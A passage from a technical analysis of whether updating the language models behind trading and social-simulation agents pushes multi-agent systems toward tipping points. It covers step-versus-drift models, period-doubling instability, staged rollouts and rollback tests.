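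They advise against relying on an information criterion here. The Akaike criterion, a relative of the BIC, favoured the deteriorating model for all three data sets, but it doesn't show how often it would be wrong. They also object to using a 5 percent false-alarm rate automatically, which means treating a false alarm as worse than a missed collapse.

The 100 percent for the ice core means that the data can distinguish these two models, but both could still be wrong. Boettiger and Hastings note that their approach assumes gradual change and does not cover abrupt parameter changes, which an update can cause.

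The omission matters because a steady drift fits a step quite well. If φ steps up halfway through a record, a straight line explains three-quarters of the variance in φ over time. With 1,400 observations on each side of the switch from Gemini to Sonnet, allowing for the step improves the deviance by about 7.9 on average, and allowing only for a steady drift improves it by about 5.9. In roughly two-thirds of such records, an analyst who compared only a constant φ with a drifting one would find significant deterioration, even though φ had changed only once.

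The analyst can fix this by adding a third model, in which the system is stable before and after the update but its recovery rate, level and noise can each step on the known date. The analyst fits all three models to the data, simulates 500 series from each, and refits all three to every series, which takes 4,500 fits. The analyst can then compare the observed deviance between the step model and the deteriorating model with the values each model typically produces. Simulation is especially useful for this pair because neither model is a special case of the other, so the standard significance tables do not apply.

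Distinguishing a step from a drift takes about four times as many observations as detecting that something changed, or roughly 11,000 in this example, because a straight line captures three-quarters of the step's variance. The two are easier to distinguish if the update came late in the record. With nine-tenths of the data before the update, a straight line captures only 27 percent of the step's variance. However, the shorter stretch after the update makes the size of the step harder to measure.

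If the analyst has measured g for both versions, the third model can use the predicted step in recovery instead of estimating it. A fourth model should combine the step with a gradual drift, since an update can arrive while the system is already approaching a tipping point. Without this fourth model, the analyst would have to choose between an update and an approaching tipping point, even though both may be happening.

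## Judging whether the update itself brought the system nearer a threshold

Suppose the fitted model shows that φ rose from 0.70 to 0.77 on the day of an update and has not moved since. A disturbance now takes 2.7 rounds to shrink by half instead of 1.9, and this slower recovery will last as long as the agents run the new version. Nothing in the record suggests that φ will keep rising. Calling this "a version change, not a loss of resilience" is therefore correct only if "loss of resilience" means a decline that is still going on, rather than slower recovery than before.

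A useful report therefore gives both numbers, the drift between updates and the total change that the updates have caused.

### A step that uses part of the margin and stops

How far the update moved the system toward a threshold depends on the kind of threshold. In the simulated market, φ = 1 − d·g reaches 1 only if the agents stop responding to the gap altogether. Switching from Gemini to Sonnet lowers g from 1.51 to 1.15, which is 24 percent of the way to zero. In the fold model, the same two values of φ mean that the control parameter has moved 47 percent of the way to the fold.

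A step of that size has lasting consequences near a fold. If a steady drift would have reached the fold in 1,000 days, the step leaves about 530. Even without any drift, ordinary noise is now more likely to carry the system over the rim of the cup. Kramers' formula, a standard result in physics, gives the average time until that happens:

average time ≈ (2π/|λ|) × e^H

H is the height of the rim relative to the strength of the noise, and in the fold model it is proportional to |λ|³. The step shrinks |λ| by 27 percent, so if H was 10 before the update, it is 3.8 afterwards, and the average time falls from about 385,000 rounds to about 1,100. The starting value of 10 is invented and the formula is only rough when H is small, but a modest step in φ can raise the risk in every later round by a large factor.

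A sudden increase in noise can do the same without changing φ. H is inversely proportional to s², so the earlier 67 percent rise in s² from more closely correlated errors would lower H from 10 to 6. Chance crossings would become about 55 times as frequent, although the system would still recover as fast as before.

### A staircase of releases

Suppose that ten releases each add 0.02 to φ, taking it from 0.70 to 0.90, with no drift between releases. A model that gives each release its own step will correctly estimate that drift as zero. Yet disturbances last more than three times as long as at the start, and if s² has not changed, the variance is 2.7 times as large.

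There is a good case for calling this an approach to a bifurcation, with the number of releases as the control parameter. The theory requires the control parameter to change slowly compared with the system's recovery. If releases are 500 rounds apart and a disturbance halves in less than seven rounds, the system has ample time to settle after each release. The parameter can change in steps, and the changes can have causes outside the system, as when phosphorus enters a lake.

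The objection is that nothing in the market makes an eleventh release raise φ again. Ten rises in a row would be unlikely by chance (1 in 1,024 if each release were equally likely to raise or lower φ), but the analyst can hardly tell whether φ rose at each release. With 500 rounds per segment, the standard error of each step is about 0.04, twice the size of the step. Only the total rise of 0.20 is clear, at more than five standard errors, and a few large steps could have produced it.

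Measuring g for each version outside the market would show whether the releases all shift it in the same direction. Ross and colleagues list their three models' scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning: 72.4 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 80.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gap sensitivity falls as the score rises, which is weak evidence that releases might share a direction, since three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. If the pattern also held across one provider's releases, a staircase would be a normal by-product of better models.

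On balance, a series of releases is an approach to a bifurcation for as long as the releases keep pushing the system in the same direction. It differs from the lake example because the margin to the threshold does not shrink between releases, so a deployer can stop the approach by declining the next one, provided the current version stays available.

Estimating how many releases are left before the threshold is much harder. The table compares the staircase above with one in which each release moves the system a tenth of the original distance to a fold.

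| Releases so far | φ, equal steps in φ | φ, equal steps towards a fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.90 | No stable state |

The two columns differ by at most about 0.02 before the tenth release, which is too little to detect in 500-round segments. After nine releases, one system can take five more before φ reaches 0.98, while the other tips at the tenth. Extrapolating φ in a straight line would therefore be dangerous.

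### A step across the boundary

An update can also use up the whole margin at once. In a thin market with d = 1.4, a value chosen for illustration, Sonnet's g of 1.15 gives a φ of −0.61. The price overshoots the value in every round, but each overshoot is smaller than the last. If all traders switch to a version with Gemini's g of 1.51, φ becomes −1.11. A 10-dollar gap turns into a gap of 11.10 dollars on the other side, then 12.40, then 13.80. The swings grow until the agents run out of cash or stock.

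No indicator could have warned of this, because φ was constant before the update and so showed no trend. In a deep market, the same change from 1.15 to 1.51 would have sped up recovery, and in the simulations by Ross and colleagues the more sensitive models tracked the value better. Under the formulas, with equal noise, Gemini and Sonnet rank in that order only if d is below about 0.75.

The analyst can check for this danger in advance without knowing d. Since 1 − φ = d·g, the new value follows from the old one and the ratio of the two gap sensitivities:

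φ(new) = 1 − (1 − φ(old)) × g(new)/g(old)

The price settles only if φ(new) stays above −1, so g may rise by a factor of at most 2/(1 − φ(old)). In the thin market this limit is 1.24, and the new version raises g by a factor of 1.31. Because φ and g are estimated with error, the increase should stay below the limit by a safety margin.

A staged rollout would give some warning, but not the usual one. The table assumes that s² stays the same while traders switch.

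| Share switched | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Lag-2 autocorrelation | Variance (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.61 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 25% | −0.74 | 0.54 | 1.4 |
| 50% | −0.86 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
| 75% | −0.99 | 0.98 | 26 |

The market crosses the boundary when 77 percent of the traders have switched. Until then, variance rises while lag-1 autocorrelation falls. An analyst who waits for both to rise will therefore get no warning, and one who looks only at autocorrelation may conclude that the market is becoming more resilient.

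The boundary at φ = −1 is a period-doubling bifurcation, beyond which a system alternates between high and low values. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) explains that whether autocorrelation rises or falls before a bifurcation depends on how fast the system oscillates at the bifurcation, and that it falls before period-doubling. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the onset of period-doubling bifurcations via dominant eigenvalue extracted from autocorrelation*, found this pattern in clumps of chick heart cells. After a drug dose, variance rose and lag-1 autocorrelation fell in some clumps before they began to alternate between long and short beats.

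Ma and colleagues estimate φ by fitting the curve φ^k to the autocorrelations at several lags k. The analyst can then compare the estimate with a fixed limit of −1 as well as follow its trend. On 23 clumps that began to alternate and 23 that did not, the estimate distinguished the two groups better than variance or lag-1 autocorrelation. A simpler precaution is to plot the lag-2 autocorrelation, which is φ² in this model and rises towards 1 as φ approaches either 1 or −1.

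Delay makes overshooting worse. If a new version takes longer to reason and trades on a price that is one round old, the price settles only while d·g is below 1, where the limit without the delay is 2. An update could therefore destabilise a market without changing the size of any order.

*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) shows that the effect of late feedback depends strongly on the type of agent. In its simulation, 240 simple programmed agents could conform or behave radically, and an institution punished radicals based on a delayed alarm signal. Agents with a fixed policy never produced runaway swings (large but bounded oscillations) at any delay. Agents that reacted at once to the alarm were stable without delay, but 96 percent of their runs had runaway swings once the delay reached about eight steps. Agents that learned from past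 punishment fell in between, with runaway swings in 66 percent of runs at a delay of 20 steps.

### Language-model populations with different margins

In the community simulated by Zhang and colleagues, the margin is the distance between the stable population size and the threshold for collapse. It shrank when about half the agents lost either benevolence or the value they placed on power. When the experimenters removed benevolence from every agent, the population soon collapsed. As they varied the share of agents affected, the outcome changed abruptly at intermediate shares instead of in proportion, so a small pilot rollout might look harmless. They ran each share only three times, so it is uncertain exactly where these jumps occur.

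Values that sound safe can also suppress the population. Agents that rejected power enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand. Emphasising power suppressed the population too. A deployer therefore cannot judge from a prompt's wording whether an edit will widen or narrow the margin. In all these runs the agents held their values from the start, so the study compares communities with different agents and does not show what happens when the agents change midway.

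Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, measured a different margin, the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of two letters and earned points if they matched. Each agent saw only its own recent interactions. The experimenters filled every agent's memory with one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. Without either intervention, populations of each model settled more often on one letter, the strong convention, than on the other, the weak one.

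| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the strong convention | Needed to overturn the weak convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The three Llama models are successive releases, so switching between them resembles a real update. Going from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made the strong convention harder to overturn but made the weak one unstable. A Llama 3.1 population that started on the weak letter abandoned it even without any committed agents. Whether such an update moves a population closer to a tipping point therefore depends on which convention the population already follows.

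The comparison is rough because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and a larger population. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the required share varies with population size until the population is large.

Fluctuations would have been a poor guide to how close these populations were to tipping. Once Llama 3 agents agreed on a letter, they never deviated from it, so variance was zero and autocorrelation was undefined. Yet a single committed agent could overturn the weak convention. Llama 3.1 agents on the strong convention occasionally deviated from it but resisted a much larger committed minority.

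In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that the models recognise the coordination game and may be reproducing results from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that agents following a known solution would not abandon an established convention, whereas the Llama 3.1 agents did. The dispute matters less for analysing updates than for social science, because a change of convention after an update is a real change even if its cause lies in the training data.

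### When to roll back and when to wait

If the price swings are widening from round to round, the deployer should roll back the update at once. At φ = −1.11 the swings double in size about every six rounds, so a deployer who waited for a 500-round window would confirm the problem long after the damage was done.

Rolling back early also makes sense when the remaining margin is small and a crossing would be hard to reverse. In the example based on Kramers' formula, the system would have about a 36 percent chance of crossing the threshold during a 500-round wait for a better estimate of φ. In such cases, a step predicted from measured gap sensitivities is a good enough reason to roll back.

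Waiting is reasonable if φ has levelled off at the level predicted from the measured g, the remaining margin is large compared with the system's usual shocks, and there is no sign of drift. In that case, the deployer should also delay the next release until the current segment is long enough to measure. If a change in measurement caused the step, rolling back the agents achieves nothing, and the analyst should rescore the old data instead.

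For a staircase, the deployer can set a limit on φ in advance, such as 0.85, and reject any release whose predicted φ exceeds it. The limit applies to the total since the first version, so ten small steps cannot each pass and together exceed it. The limit should be well below 1 because, as the table of releases shows, a system with φ = 0.89 may be one release away from a fold.

A rollback is another step, so the formula for φ(new) applies to it too. Conditions may have changed since the old version last ran. Suppose a deployer moved all traders from Gemini to Sonnet in a deep market, and the market has since thinned to d = 1.4. The price still settles, with φ = −0.61. Going back to Gemini would take φ to −1.11 and cause the instability that the deployer wanted to avoid.

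Restoring the old version may also fail to restore the old state. If a community has already shrunk below its original threshold, restoring the agents' benevolence would probably not stop the decline. Conventions can be just as hard to recover. In populations of a DeepSeek model, Flint and colleagues found a pair of conventions for which committed agents making up 3 percent of the population could cause a switch in one direction, but switching back took more than 63 percent. For another pair, the population switched by itself and no number of committed agents could reverse it. After a rollback, a deployer might therefore have to reset the agents' memories, which would also remove habits they picked up from the newer version.

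### Using a rollback as a test

If the deployer does roll back, the analyst gains a second comparison between the versions. Suppose the old version runs for 500 rounds, the new one for 500 and the old one again for 500, and the average φ in the three segments is 0.70, 0.81 and 0.78. If any drift is steady, it affects the middle segment exactly as much as the average of the outer two. The effect of the new version is therefore

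0.81 − (0.70 + 0.78)/2 = 0.07

The two segments with the old version differ by 0.08, which suggests a drift of 0.04 per segment. A deployer who looked only at the rise from 0.70 to 0.81 would overestimate the update's effect, and one who looked only at the fall from 0.81 to 0.78 would underestimate it. The standard errors are about 0.03 for the effect of the version and 0.04 for the difference between the outer segments, so both results would be suggestive at best.

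The timing of the rollback can bias this test. Deployers are most likely to roll back when the estimate of φ is unusually high, and such an estimate is often partly due to chance. The next estimate would then tend to be lower even if the new version stayed in place. To avoid this, the analyst can let the new version run for a further segment before the rollback, if the margin to the threshold allows it, and leave out the data that prompted the decision.

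A deployer with several unconnected markets can roll back a randomly chosen half of them and compare the change in φ between the two halves. With ten similar markets and 500 rounds before and after the rollback in each, a true effect of 0.07 would be about 2.6 standard errors. Both halves are exposed to the same news over the same period, and chance decides which markets are rolled back, so neither a common drift nor the deployer's choice of when to roll back can explain the difference.
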